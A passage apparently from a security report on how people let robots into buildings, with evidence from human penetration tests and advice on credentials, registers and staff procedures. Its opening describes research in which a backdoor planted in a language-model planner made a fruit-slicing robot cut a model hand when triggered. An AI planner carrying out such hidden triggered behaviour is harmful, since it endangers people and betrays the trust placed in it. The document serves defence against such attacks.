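An attacker may be able to use a robot that is already at work instead of bringing one. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports on research at Binghamton University into *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and that a particular trigger switches on. Many newer robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a spoken request into a list of steps. The researchers planted a backdoor in such a planner. When the trigger appeared, a robot meant to slice fruit cut a model of a human hand instead.

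The team also designed a defence, based on a language model, which they say could catch such an attack before the robot carries it out. They presented both pieces of work at a robotics conference in 2026. The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own robot, so the work doesn't show that any robot in use has a backdoor, or how easily an outsider could plant one in a commercial product. The robot didn't ask anybody for help, but asking for help can be a step in a robot's plan, as it was for the CoBots, so a corrupted planner could presumably add an improper request.

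A backdoor would be harder to notice than a remote takeover, because nobody has to be steering the robot when it misbehaves, and it can do its job normally until the trigger appears. It could work in a building for months, giving the staff good reason to trust it. When it did misbehave, it would look to them like a robot whose own AI system had made a bad decision.

The CoBots show how useful that trust could be to an attacker. When a CoBot named a floor, somebody pressed the elevator button, usually with no way of knowing whether the robot had an errand there and little reason to wonder. A hijacked CoBot could have made an identical request to people who had already helped it many times. Staff who found a robot irritating would still not doubt that it belonged in the building, so even that robot would have this advantage.

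It is still uncertain how much people would trust a familiar robot if it made an unusual request. The people who poured orange juice on a plant for a faulty robot had only just met it. To find out, researchers would need to have a robot that had done ordinary work in a building for months ask to be let into a room where it had never worked, and count how many people let it in.

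## What human intruders and penetration tests show

Auditors, universities and security firms have measured how often people succeed in talking their way past guards and receptionists. They have done so mostly through *penetration tests*, in which an organisation authorises someone to break in so that it can find its weaknesses before a criminal does. These tests are the only large record of people getting past physical security by deception. They are also the closest substitute for a human comparison, which the door studies at Harvard and Ghent lacked.

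### Undercover testers at airports

The largest set of tests took place at American airports. Between December 1998 and April 1999, staff of the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General tried to get into the secure areas of eight major airports, where everyone must display an approved identity badge. They got in on 117 of 173 attempts (68%), according to Stefani (2000), in *Aviation Security*. By coincidence, they also boarded aircraft 117 times. Passengers were already on 18 of those aircraft, and in 12 cases the testers were seated and ready for departure when the test ended.

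The testers followed employees through doors, walked through cargo facilities and drove through vehicle gates. Stefani says that most of the entries that led to an aircraft would have failed if employees had done what the rules required, such as making sure a door closed behind them or challenging the person who followed. *Airport Access Control* (1999), the audit report, also blames airports, airlines and the regulator's policies and oversight.

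Booth and colleagues write that undercover agents nearly always got in during these tests, which fits only the piggybacking attempts. The usual figure for those is 71 successes in 75 attempts (95%), though Stefani's testimony gives no separate figure for piggybacking. If those 75 attempts were among the 173, the testers succeeded on 46 of the other 98 (47%), so following an employee through a door worked about twice as often as the other routes.

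Much of this "piggybacking" was probably tailgating, because an employee who walks on while a door swings shut hasn't agreed to let anyone in. The airport tests therefore measure how often staff fail to stop an intruder, not how often they help one, as the door studies do.

The New Republic's *Boarding Pass* reports that in 1999 the department's agents, with no visible identification, passed 229 airport staff and were challenged 53 times (23%). An intruder often has to pass several people, which makes a challenge more likely. If each employee independently had a 23% chance of challenging an intruder, someone would challenge an intruder who passed five of them about 73% of the time. But employees probably take their cue from one another, and a person who is already inside looks as if they belong there.

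The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport security, ran about 3,000 tests at 79 airports in spring 1999 and called its results "strikingly" different. In 96% of the tests, no tester spent three minutes or more on an aircraft without being challenged. The Inspector General's office reviewed the same data but counted entries into secure areas instead, and found that the testers had got in 56% of the time.

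| Period | Tested by | Airports | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 1993 | Inspector General | – | 75% (15 of 20) |
| December 1998 to April 1999 | Inspector General | 8 | 68% (117 of 173) |
| Spring 1999 | FAA | 79 | 56% |
| December 1999 to January 2000 | FAA | 10 | 40% |
| February to March 2000 | FAA | 83 | 31% |
| November 2001 to February 2002 | Federal investigators | – | 48% |

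The 1993 figure comes from a newspaper column, Creators' *Airport In-Security*. The testers that year wore casual clothes and no identification, and acted in ways "intended to prompt suspicion". Mead (1999), in *Aviation Security*, found many of the same failures and concluded that people were still the main weakness in access control.

The fall from 56% to 31% is the most encouraging part of the record. An FAA official told a US Senate hearing in April 2000 that an especially intensive round of tests had begun that February and would continue indefinitely. Stefani attributes the fall to the testing and the corrections that followed. Some of those corrections did not depend on employees becoming more alert. At one airport where staff kept letting testers in, the FAA demanded action, and guards at the doors then controlled access effectively. The measure may also have changed, since Stefani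 describes the later rates as entries "without being challenged", which could exclude testers who were challenged after getting in. Smida (2000), in *Access Control*, describes a scheme called "Bogus Bobs" that pays staff for making challenges.

The 48% figure is harder to interpret. It is the share of tests in which investigators reached the tarmac or secretly boarded an aircraft. CNN (2002) took it from an official memo about tests in the months after the September 11 attacks, when airports were on heightened alert. The department's deputy secretary said that these testers had trained very aggressively and had orders to work as hard as they could, so staff may have faced a harder test than in 2000. Even so, employees did not reliably keep strangers out, despite the national emergency.

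No further rates have been published. The Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General tested access to secure areas again, and both *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Secured Airport Areas* (2012) and *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019) report that the testers found vulnerabilities, but the numbers are secret.

### Handing over the office keys

The airport tests had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of training from everything else that changed. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with one, run by researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Following a script, 31 people playing "offenders" visited the offices of 118 employees and asked them to hand over their office keys. Some of the employees had already received information about this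 kind of deception.

Among employees who had received no warning, 62.5% gave up their keys, compared with 37% of those who had been warned. These percentages match 40 of 64 and 20 of 54 employees, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about 8 to 43 percentage points. The warning almost certainly helped, but its effect may have been small or large. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a later summary by Bullée, gives 59% for the unwarned group, which makes little difference to the result.

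Most employees who had not been warned gave a stranger a key. That is a bigger concession than holding a door, because someone with a key can come back when the office is empty. The result suggests that high rates of door-holding don't need an explanation specific to robots.

The 37% who still hand over a key after a warning would be a serious problem for a building. Suppose an intruder can ask three employees in turn, each decides independently, and nobody who refuses reports the attempt. At least one would hand over a key about 95% of the time without a warning and 75% of the time with one. Training of this kind protects a building much better if the people who refuse also report the attempt.

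The benefit of training also fades with time. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending out spam and asked them to download and run a program to fix it. CREST reports that 40% of untrained staff and 17% of trained staff complied, although the paper itself puts the untrained rate at 46%. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the training and the attack. University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) also concludes that education works only if the attack comes soon afterwards. Because so few people were called, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how quickly the effect wears off.

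In a 2003 statement to the commission investigating the September 11 attacks, Mead similarly warned that vigilance at airports can fade as time passes after an attack. The FAA recorded its falling rates over repeated tests, while the Twente employees received a single campaign. Regular tests may work better because they keep reminding people, but nobody compared the two approaches in the same workplace.

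Across Bullée's three experiments, neither sex nor age by itself predicted which employees complied. Length of service mattered in only one experiment, which used deceptive emails. In that experiment, young employees with few years at the university seemed most vulnerable.

Half of the visitors who asked for keys also claimed authority, which made no significant difference to compliance. With about 59 employees in each group, the margin of error is around 18 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée, 2018) analysed successful attacks described in the literature and found that attackers used authority considerably more often than any other principle of persuasion. This seems to suggest that authority helps, but the analysis leaves out failed attempts, so it shows only which method attackers favour. They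 might have done just as well with another.

### Badges, uniforms and a letter of permission

People may be more likely to accept a claim of authority when an object supports it. In 2000, undercover agents from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried to enter 19 federal sites and two airports. They posed as plain-clothes police officers and carried fake badges and identification. GAO's *Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (2000) reports that they got into all 21 and that nobody challenged their credentials. The lower end of the confidence interval for their success rate is 84%.

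The badge also got the agents past the other checks. Testimony at a US House of Representatives hearing describes guards waving them around metal detectors and never searching their briefcases. A building with several layers of security may have only one in practice if the same false claim gets an intruder through all of them.

Real intruders have used similar pretexts. The New Republic describes a thief who repeatedly walked through security at Los Angeles airport in a fake pilot's uniform. Mead's *Actions Needed to Improve Aviation Security* lists an investigation of a civilian who used a false FAA card to get into the cockpit on three flights. Airport staff see pilots and inspectors every day, so they had little reason to question either intruder. The cookie delivery at Harvard had the same advantage because deliveries are common in student dormitories.

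Challenging an intruder can also work. According to the TSA, which now runs airport screening, a woman approached an exit door at Boston's Logan airport and showed two security officers pictures on a phone that she said were FBI credentials. She had no boarding pass or identification. The officers kept her out and called a supervisor, who became suspicious of her story. The officers had specific documents to ask for and a colleague to call, whereas an office worker holding a door often has neither. However, the TSA was publicising its own success, and an agency is less likely to publicise a case in which an impostor got through.

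In the best-known case involving authorised testers, a challenge led to the police becoming involved. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security company Coalfire, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa in September 2019 at the request of the state's court system. They said in their joint statement on the settlement (2026) that the courts had authorised physical tests at five locations. The written rules allowed them to pick locks provided they caused no significant damage, according to Briefly's summary of an Ars Technica report.

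The case is evidence about whether written permission protects testers, not about how readily staff comply, because the two men didn't have to persuade anyone to open a door. At first, six law enforcement officials checked the men's account and told them they were free to go, their lawyer says in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The men were then arrested and spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges, which prosecutors later reduced to trespass.

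The county attorney dropped the trespass charges in January 2020. According to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020), the sheriff meant to protect the courthouse and the testers the information inside it. The state courts had approved the test, but the county sheriff, who was responsible for guarding the building, had not. Six years later the county paid the men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). Because the suit was settled, it produced no ruling on whose permission would have been enough.

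A careful organisation would therefore get written permission for a penetration test from everyone with authority over the building, including its owner and any tenant whose space the test will enter. It would also make sure that someone who can confirm the permission will answer the phone at night, and it should decide whether to tell the local police beforehand. A test with a robot needs the same preparation, plus a person close enough to explain the robot to a police officer.

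Managers' permission for a test leaves open what testers may do to employees. *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues, 2010) notes that these tests usually depend on deceiving staff. Done badly, they can upset people, invade their privacy, damage their trust in their employer and lead to lawsuits. The paper proposes two ways of running a test that reduce its effect on employees. Dimkov and Pieters, in *Physical Penetration Testing*, add that testers meet employees face to face and try to get them to break a policy, which raises safety questions that a test of a computer network does not.

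### A person and a robot at the same door

Human intruders seem to succeed more often than robots with no delivery to make. Testers got into secure areas 68% of the time in the 1999 audit, and 62.5% of unwarned employees at Twente gave up their keys, while people at Harvard and Ghent let in robots without a delivery about 40% of the time. A gap of this size would fit the estimate that a person in Pepper's place would have got in about 65% of the time, which is based on people being less generous towards machines.

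The match could easily be a coincidence. The airport testers often needed only a door left open, and the Twente visitors wanted an object, not entry. In the FAA's last two rounds, human testers did no better than the robots. The data are enough to reject the idea that people guard doors well against humans and fail only with robots, but not to determine whether a human or a robot would do better at a particular entrance.

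Some individual differences between human and robot intruders are clearer.

| Difference | Human intruder | Robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Fake badges worked at 21 of 21 sites | Can carry a company's name, but has no familiar kind of badge | Measured for humans and for a delivery disguise; inferred for robot badges |
| Getting through a door | Can slip in before it closes | May need someone to hold it | Measured at airports and at Harvard |
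| Attention | Can pass for staff or a visitor | People stare, laugh and take photographs | Observed in field studies |
| Challenges | 53 from 229 airport staff | 4 from 20 office staff | Measured, but in different settings |
| Giving offence | A refusal can feel rude | Has no feelings to hurt | Inferred from laboratory studies |
| Waiting | Looks suspicious after a while | Can stand at a door for hours | Inferred |
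| Recording | Has to hide a camera | Normally has cameras in plain view | A fact about the machines; its use by intruders is inferred |
| Numbers | Each extra person risks arrest | One operator may be able to run several from elsewhere | Inferred |

Airport staff challenged testers 23% of the time, and office staff challenged Pepper 20% of the time. The similarity is surprising because a robot is much more conspicuous than a person in ordinary clothes. The confidence interval for Pepper runs from 6% to 44%, so the true rates could differ widely. The situations also differed, since Pepper spoke directly to each person and many of the airport staff may hardly have noticed the tester. Still, there is no sign that people question a robot's presence more because it attracts attention.

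Credentials probably help human intruders more than robots. Guards know what a police badge means and have been taught to respect it. No such convention exists for robots, so a guard has no particular reason to accept a certificate on a robot's screen, but also no standard for recognising a false one. A logo and a parcel were enough to get a robot inside at Harvard, but no one has tested whether an official-looking permit would work as well.

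The robot's greatest handicap is that it can't open doors. An employee who doesn't look back will let in a human tailgater, but not a robot that is too slow to reach the door before it closes. This handicap will shrink as robots become faster or learn to open doors, and it doesn't exist at entrances with automatic doors.

If people feel less need to be polite to a robot, they may find it easier to refuse its requests, but also easier to walk past it without telling anyone. Nobody has measured how often people report a robot compared with a human stranger.

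Repeated attempts and additional intruders help because only one attempt needs to succeed. In the Ghent results, a persistent robot had roughly a two-in-three chance of getting in. If three such robots tried separate entrances, and each had that chance independently, at least one would get in about 96% of the time. Even if each had only a 35% chance, the low end of the estimate, the figure would be 73%. A team of people could do the same, but each member would risk arrest, while the operator of three robots risks mainly losing the machines.

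The calculation fails if guards at different entrances share information. One report to a security desk could alert the guards at every other door, and a second unfamiliar robot on the same evening would look far more suspicious than the first. Investigators may also be able to trace a captured robot through its recordings, serial numbers or link to its controller, even though they have nobody to question.

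## Securing buildings against robots that ask for help

A person who meets a robot at a locked door has only a few seconds and little information with which to judge it. A delivery disguise, a fluent answer or a hijacked robot's genuine markings could mislead them. It is therefore safer to arrange a building so that nobody at the door has to judge a robot's purpose.

The simplest rule is that people never open doors for robots, but this is practical only if authorised robots can get through doors without help. Booth and colleagues ask whether helping a robot into a building would always be overtrust once a standard system for authorising robots exists. Under such a system, a robot that asks a passer-by for help either has broken down or has no right to enter, and the passer-by should call someone in both cases.

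The rule also makes a robot's request for help stronger evidence of an intruder. Suppose a building's robots go through doors 50 times a working day, and an intruder's robot turns up once in 500 working days. If people open all the doors, they hear 25,000 genuine requests for every false one. If the doors open automatically for authorised robots 999 times in 1,000, people hear only 25 genuine requests for every false one. These numbers are invented, and most calls would still concern a faulty robot, but the robot's owner would want to know about the fault anyway.

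### Doors that open for authorised robots

A *machine credential* is a digital proof of identity that a robot, or the server managing it, sends to the building's access control system. The system checks the credential and opens the door, as it would for an employee's card. METI, Japan's economy ministry, lists the steps in the Japanese industry standard RFA B 0002. The robot drives to a waiting position and registers to use the door. The security system switches off the door's alarm, and the robot requests that the door open. After the robot goes through, the system confirms that the door has closed, switches the alarm back on and cancels the registration.

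The Japan Robot Association's results report, *令和５年度成果報告書* (2024), describes a trial that used this standard in a research building. A guard robot and a cleaning robot crossed four security zones without human help, passing through an automatic door, a security gate and an electrically locked door. This shows that the method works for authorised robots, but the trial did not test whether an unauthorised robot could get through.

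Connecting robots to doors also gives attackers a new target. JARA's *令和６年度成果報告書* (2025), the following year's report, warns that the connection affects a building's security and that every outside system linked to the alarms needs protection. In a trial at a company's headquarters, the connected systems authenticated each other and encrypted their messages. The alarm system switched off one sensor at a time as a robot moved, so the rest of the floor stayed protected. A cleaning robot that couldn't communicate with the alarms needed them switched off across a whole floor. When a timer switched them off, the floor had to stay unprotected for longer than the cleaning took, in case the robot ran late.

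International standards for these connections are still being prepared. Work on lifts and automatic doors began in November 2025, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Robotics — Infrastructure for robot applications — Part 2* will cover the data that robots exchange with lifts and doors, and what happens in a fire or power cut, but not specific message protocols. Security systems appear in the series only as one item in the general framework, and ISO plans to develop further parts as the market needs them.

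Singapore's standard *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2025) covers data exchange, hardware and safety. A manager who buys a compliant system should still ask the supplier how it would keep out a robot with a stolen or false credential.

Machine credentials don't stop an employee from holding the door. The *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, notes that nobody can persuade or threaten an automatic system, but that such a system can't by itself keep out an intruder who has an authorised person's help. An employee who believes a false delivery story gives that help unknowingly.

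A portal that admits one entrant at a time would make such help harder to give. myctrl.tools' *PE-3(8) Access Control Vestibules*, a copy of guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes a space between two interlocking doors that holds people while someone verifies their authorisation. Some portals scan this space with ultrasound, and larger ones also have a pressure mat, according to the trade magazine Intersec (2019). If the sensors detect a second person, the portal sounds an alarm and blocks passage.

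These sensors are designed to detect a second person, though, and might register a knee-high robot beside an employee as a suitcase. A manager should test each portal with a real robot, since NPSA warns that a good result at one portal doesn't show that the others work. An intruder can also follow an authorised robot through a door when no guard is nearby, and confirming that the door has closed doesn't show whether anyone else came through.

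### A register of robots and a place for deliveries

Residents at Harvard had no list of authorised robots to check. A register would give one to residents, or at least to the person they call. It should record what each authorised robot looks like, where it may go and at what hours, when its permission expires, and the name and phone number of a person responsible for it. Listing only "the facilities department" is not enough, because somebody has to answer the phone and know what the robot is doing.

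Buildings should log and escort a contractor's robot as they would a human visitor. For visitor records, CSF Tools' *PE-8*, which reproduces NIST guidance, lists the visitor's organisation and identification, the times of entry and departure, the purpose of the visit and the person visited. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, recommends that someone accompany visitors and contractors at all times. Under NPSA's guide, escorted visitors get no electronic pass, and a robot that comes once to clean the windows doesn't need one either.

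The advice on vehicles fits robots even better. ProtectUK says that sites should ideally admit only vehicles that are booked in and expected, and should not rely on number plate recognition alone, because it identifies only the plate. A logo or serial number on a robot has the same weakness, since an intruder can copy it.

Deliveries need a separate rule because the delivery story worked so well. If outside robots always hand over their goods at a locker or desk before the secured area, a delivery is no longer a reason to let them through the inner door. NIST's guidance on equipment entering a building, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-16 Delivery and Removal*, similarly suggests restricting access to delivery areas and isolating them from the systems that need protection. The building's own robot can then take the goods upstairs. METI describes a robot that collects parcels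 at the entrance and brings them to the recipient company's door.

Someone at the handover point should also check what arrives. Booth and colleagues note that an intruder could leave a robot that seems to be switched off, like a parcel with a note asking passers-by to carry it inside. An outsider could also hide something in a trusted robot's open compartment, so the compartment should lock. No published experiment has tested whether a register or a handover point keeps robots out.

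### How often a persistent robot gets in

Until a building has such doors and portals, its security depends on how passers-by respond. Suppose a robot asks one person after another to let it in. Each person admits it with probability *a*, challenges it with probability *c*, and otherwise ignores it. A challenge ends the attempt.

The robot gets in at the first encounter with probability *a*. It gets in at the second encounter if the first person ignores it and the second admits it, which has probability (1 − *a* − *c*)*a*. For the third encounter, the probability is (1 − *a* − *c*)²*a*, and so on. The probability that the robot eventually gets in is the sum of this series, *a*/(*a* + *c*).

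The Ghent figures (*a* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2) give 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The other rows below are hypothetical.

| Situation | Admit (*a*) | Challenge (*c*) | Eventual entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Fewer people admit the robot, but no more challenge it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Everyone who ignored the robot challenges it instead | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Fewer admit it and more challenge it | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
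| Hardly anyone admits it and nobody challenges it | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |

The odds of entry are *a* to *c*, so doubling the challenges helps as much as halving the admissions. The share of people who ignore the robot doesn't affect these odds, because ignoring it leaves the decision to the next person. In the last row, a manager who looked only at the 5% admission rate would feel safe, but the robot would get in after asking 20 people on average.

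Training that only makes people less willing to help would therefore be less effective than it seems. If a warning reduced admissions in Ghent by the same proportion as it reduced key handovers at Twente, *a* would fall from 0.4 to about 0.24. The robot would still get in 54% of the time unless more people also challenged it.

The model assumes that people decide independently, that their behaviour stays the same, and that there is always another passer-by. If a patrol instead removes the robot after it has met *n* people, the probability of entry is the earlier figure multiplied by 1 − (1 − *a* − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *a* = 0.1, *c* = 0.2 and a patrol after three people, it falls from 33% to 22%. Ignoring a robot can therefore delay its entry, but the delay helps only if a guard or someone watching a camera intervenes.

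The assumption that a challenge always ends the attempt is more doubtful. Wolfert and colleagues don't report that anyone who challenged Pepper had it removed. If only half of all challenges lead to removal, the Ghent figure rises from 67% to 80%, and the 14% in the table becomes 25%. An intruder can also come back. A robot with a 14% chance of getting in on each visit would have a 54% chance of getting in at least once in five visits, unless the first challenge put the whole site on alert.

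The Ghent estimate is also very rough, because it is based on only 12 people. Nobody has shown that a real building can reach 10% admissions and 60% challenges. The model is more useful for comparing measures than for predicting what will happen at a particular door.

### What staff should do

Staff who challenge a robot should not rely on its answer, which may be convincing but false. They therefore need a short script that ends the conversation, such as "Robots don't come in this way. I'm calling the desk." They should keep the door shut, call the desk and say where the robot is. They don't need to stay and argue with it or try to move it.

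The number to call should be on the door and on the back of staff cards. Staff should never use a number or web address shown on the robot, since whoever sent the robot may have put it there. The person who takes the call checks the register, phones the robot's owner, sends someone to the door and alerts the other entrances.

Groups at Harvard were more willing than individuals to admit the plain robot. Whatever the reason, people in a group need to know who is supposed to act. One clear rule is that the person whose card opens the door is responsible for everything that comes through it. This fits the laboratory finding that people enforce a rule more reliably when one of them is a slightly more natural choice to do so, but nobody has tried the door rule with robots.

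ProtectUK recommends training staff to overcome bad habits, such as holding doors open, and making sure they feel safe and empowered to challenge people or report suspicions. For robots, this should include thanking employees who stop a legitimate robot. If a manager instead complains that a parcel was late, the employee will probably let the next robot through. The training also needs repeating, because the effect of training at Twente faded. Signs and instructions aren't enough on their own, since some people let robots in despite signs at Harvard and strict orders to staff in Ghent.

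Some requests come from robots that are already inside the building and may be legitimate, so refusing entry at the door is not enough. Before plugging in a device, opening sealed post, switching off an alarm or breaking any other rule for a robot, staff should confirm the request through a *second channel*. This means contacting a responsible person by a route the robot doesn't control, such as a phone number from the register. In the Ghent cleaning experiment, a call to a supervisor would have given someone a chance to stop the trainees from plugging in the stray USB stick.

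The employee should ask the person they call whether the robot is theirs and whether they told it to have the USB stick plugged in. The second question might expose a hijacked robot, which would pass the first. The call may also help by making the employee pause, since measures that encouraged analytical thinking reduced overtrust in an experiment on AI advice. The rule must not apply to leaving a building in an emergency, when a delay could be more dangerous than the robot.

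### When the robot is authorised

Checks at the door won't catch a hijacked robot, or one whose own AI system starts making improper requests, because its credential and its entry in the register are genuine. Building operators therefore have to limit what any authorised robot can do.

NPSA recommends giving each user of an access control system only the rights their role requires, and never creating a "super-user" with unrestricted access. The same principle suits robots. A robot that delivers post to the second and third floors between nine and five should have a credential that works only on those floors at those hours and expires after a few months. Someone who hijacked it at midnight then couldn't get it out of its charging room unless a person opened the door. Access systems can also raise an alarm if a card holder is in a secured area outside the permitted time.

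The rule against opening doors for robots must apply to familiar robots too. If staff hold a door whenever the post robot's credential fails, the credential no longer limits where the robot can go. Before letting the robot through, somebody should ask its owner why it is at that door.

Logs can reveal smaller changes in behaviour. *PE-3 Physical Access Control*, another copy of NIST guidance, includes keeping records of physical access at entry points. For robots, the access system should also compare each door request with the robot's assigned tasks. If a robot asks to enter the server room when it has no delivery there, the request is suspicious even if the door stays locked. Another setting, *anti-passback*, prevents a credential from being used to enter an area twice without leaving in between. This could expose a copied credential if the real robot is already inside. But alerts help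 only if somebody reads them, and NPSA notes that operators get used to ignoring alerts that occur regularly.

The building also needs a way to stop a robot without relying on the robot's own software, which the attacker may control. The security desk can cancel the robot's credential so that doors and lifts no longer respond to it, and someone can press a stop button on the machine. Staff should know where the button is. Singapore Standards eShop's *Interoperability between central command and/or robotics middleware and autonomous mobile robots* (2025) sets requirements for connecting several fleets within the same premises. Such a central system could let the desk stop every robot at once, but an attacker who took it over might be able to steer them all.

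The manufacturer's remote access also needs limits. NPSA's rules for outside engineers require an administrator or supervisor to authorise each login, and building managers could require the same of the company that maintains their robots. Security standards for robots are developing unevenly. A 2025 American standard introduced cybersecurity requirements for industrial robots, according to Wiley Industry News (2025), but that category doesn't include delivery and cleaning robots.

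### Testing a site with a robot

Few of these measures have direct evidence behind them.

| Measure | Finding that supports it | Evidence for the measure itself |
|---|---|---|
| Doors that check machine credentials | People let in robots that had none | Trials with authorised robots, none with an intruder's |
| Portals for one entrant | Staff held the door in Ghent | Sensors exist for people; detection of robots unknown |
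| Register with a named owner | Harvard residents did not check the delivery story | Reasoned |
| Delivery handover outside | The delivery disguise worked in both door studies | Reasoned |
| Warning staff | Most unwarned employees at Twente gave up their keys | Experiment with human visitors |
| Repeated tests | Entry rates at US airports fell during intensive testing | Observation without a comparison group |
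| One responsible person in a group | Groups admitted the plain robot more often | Reasoned, with indirect laboratory support |
| Confirmation through a second channel | Trainees plugged in a stray USB stick | Reasoned |
| Limited rights, logs and a stop | Whoever hijacks a robot gains the trust people have in it | Standard practice for human users; reasoned for robots |

Managers who want to know whether these security measures work in their building will have to test them there. The Harvard experiment is a good starting point. The security guard knew about it, and the researchers explained the study to people afterwards and let them choose whether to be included. They even ran after residents who had avoided the door because of the robot.

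A site test needs the same care, along with the written permission that any penetration test requires. The operator should be close enough to step in if someone is frightened. Some people at Harvard mentioned a bomb, so the robot should carry its load in a clear box and make no threats. The test should not include a fake fire or any request that would be dangerous to carry out.

Employees should learn what happened soon after the test, and their managers should receive results for each door, without names. Punishing people who let the robot in would teach their colleagues to avoid robots, which in the model protects the building no better than happening to ignore them. If the test includes the security desk's response, the desk can't know about the test in advance, but a supervisor who can stop it must know.

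For each encounter, the testers should record whether people admitted, challenged or ignored the robot, how many were present, and whether anyone reported it. They should also time how long it took desk staff to learn of the robot, someone to reach it, and staff at the other entrances to receive a warning. They should randomly alternate the robot with a human strander who makes the same request at the same door, to find out whether robots are a special problem. A few encounters with a genuine robot that has broken down would show how often staff obstruct legitimate work.

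The number of trials needed depends on what the manager wants to know. If the true admission rate is 40%, a small test of five encounters has a 92% chance of producing at least one admission. Measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 encounters. If people in the building refuse the robot 36 times in a row, the manager can be reasonably confident that the admission rate is below 10%, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval.

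Testers need more data to compare admission rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% after training, they would need about 80 encounters before the training and 80 after. To estimate *a*/(*a* + *c*), the share who admit the robot among people who either admit or challenge it, to within ten percentage points, they would need about 85 such people. If 40% of people ignore the robot, as in Ghent, it would have to approach about 140 people to reach that number.

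Most buildings can't supply that many independent encounters because news of the robot would spread, as it did at Harvard. In an office of 200 people, it would get around within hours. Testers can spread encounters over several doors and months, or a company with many sites can combine its results. Otherwise, a small test is better used to find faults than to report a percentage. Even ten encounters can show, for example, that nobody knew which number to call.

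### The cost of turning robots away

Banning all robots would give up useful work, though the rule would be easy to explain. In METI's booklet, a hotel group reports that it cut its daily cleaning time by about 5% with cleaning robots, and that its restaurants cut table-clearing time by about 15%. A company in a Tokyo office tower reports saving the cost of two guards' work by using one guard robot. The booklet promotes robots, so it may have selected successful cases, but the savings are plausible.

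Letting robots in safely also costs money. JARA reports that adapting lifts for robots was still expensive and slow in 2025. Building owners who can't afford it can have robots contact a named employee instead of asking passers-by. This preserves the rule that passers-by never open doors for robots, but the employee has to be available. The trial at the company headquarters was part of a project that also developed a service to turn a robot's notification into an email, text message or phone call.

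Handing over deliveries at the entrance takes up people's time. If 200 people a day each spend four extra minutes fetching a parcel, that adds up to about 13 hours a day. Lockers reduce the waiting, but people still have to walk to the entrance. For lunch orders in a busy tower, managers might reasonably accept more risk and let one delivery company's registered robots use a single lift.

Refusing an assistive robot can do more serious harm, because it excludes the robot's user. Some people may depend on a robot to carry their belongings, or attend a meeting through one because they can't leave home. ProtectUK lists the Equality Act among the laws that British access systems must comply with. The register should include such robots under their users' names, and reception should be able to issue a credential for the day. A portal that admits one entrant at a time would count a person and their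 robot as two, so there should be a staffed door beside it.

Robots that guide evacuations create the hardest conflict between verifying a robot's request and acting quickly. Nearly everyone followed the robot in the smoke and alarm experiments, which would be useful if it guided them well but dangerous if someone had hijacked it. People can't reasonably be required to phone someone before following a robot out of a burning building. It would be safer for the fire plan to name any robot that will act as a guide, for drills to include it, and for staff to learn that marked exits and fire wardens take priority over it. Other robots should get out of the way. In the Japanese trial with four security zones, robots had a marked area to withdraw to in an emergency.

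Fire alarms also weaken physical security, because many doors unlock automatically when one sounds. ProtectUK advises that security should never compromise safety, so those doors have to stay unlocked. A robot could drive in while everyone is leaving, so someone should check the building for machines as well as people before staff return.

### Four kinds of building

A dormitory can't train its residents the way an employer trains staff, and new ones arrive every year, so it depends most on measures that require little effort from them. Robots from outside should stop at lockers in the lobby, and the inner door should display a short instruction and the guard's number. A full-height portal would be expensive and unpleasant in someone's home. Residents often arrive in groups late in the evening, when food deliveries are also common, so a guard is most useful near the entrance at those hours.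 In blocks of flats with children, parents should know the rule too, because children conformed to robots more readily than adults did.

The challenge script and the register are more useful in an office, because it can train its staff and repeat the tests. Many offices share a building with other companies, and METI's description of the Japanese standard separates the areas that the landlord manages from those that tenants control. A landlord's cleaning robot should therefore have no automatic right to enter a tenant's rooms, and each tenant should be able to see which robots have access to its floor.

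Hospitals have to let the public in and avoid long delays, so strict control of the front entrance would achieve little. They should focus on securing inner doors, such as those to drug storage and record rooms, and make sure their own robots can pass through them without asking busy staff for help. HealthXchange's *Changi General Hospital, CapitaLand Investment and KONE collaborate to advance the integration* (2022) describes test sites in Singapore for connecting robots to lifts and doors. If a robot carrying medicine gets stuck, staff should deliver the medicine themselves and leave the robot where it is, so that the patient doesn't have to wait while someone checks whether the robot is genuine.

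Data centres can reasonably adopt the strictest measures, because they have few visitors and a breach could do great damage. Outside robots should never go beyond the delivery bay, and everyone who enters should go through a portal that staff have tested with robots of several sizes. Any robot that works among the servers can stay there permanently, with a credential that doesn't open the outer doors. If it asks staff to connect a device or open a cabinet, they should refuse until the person responsible for the robot has confirmed the job by phone.
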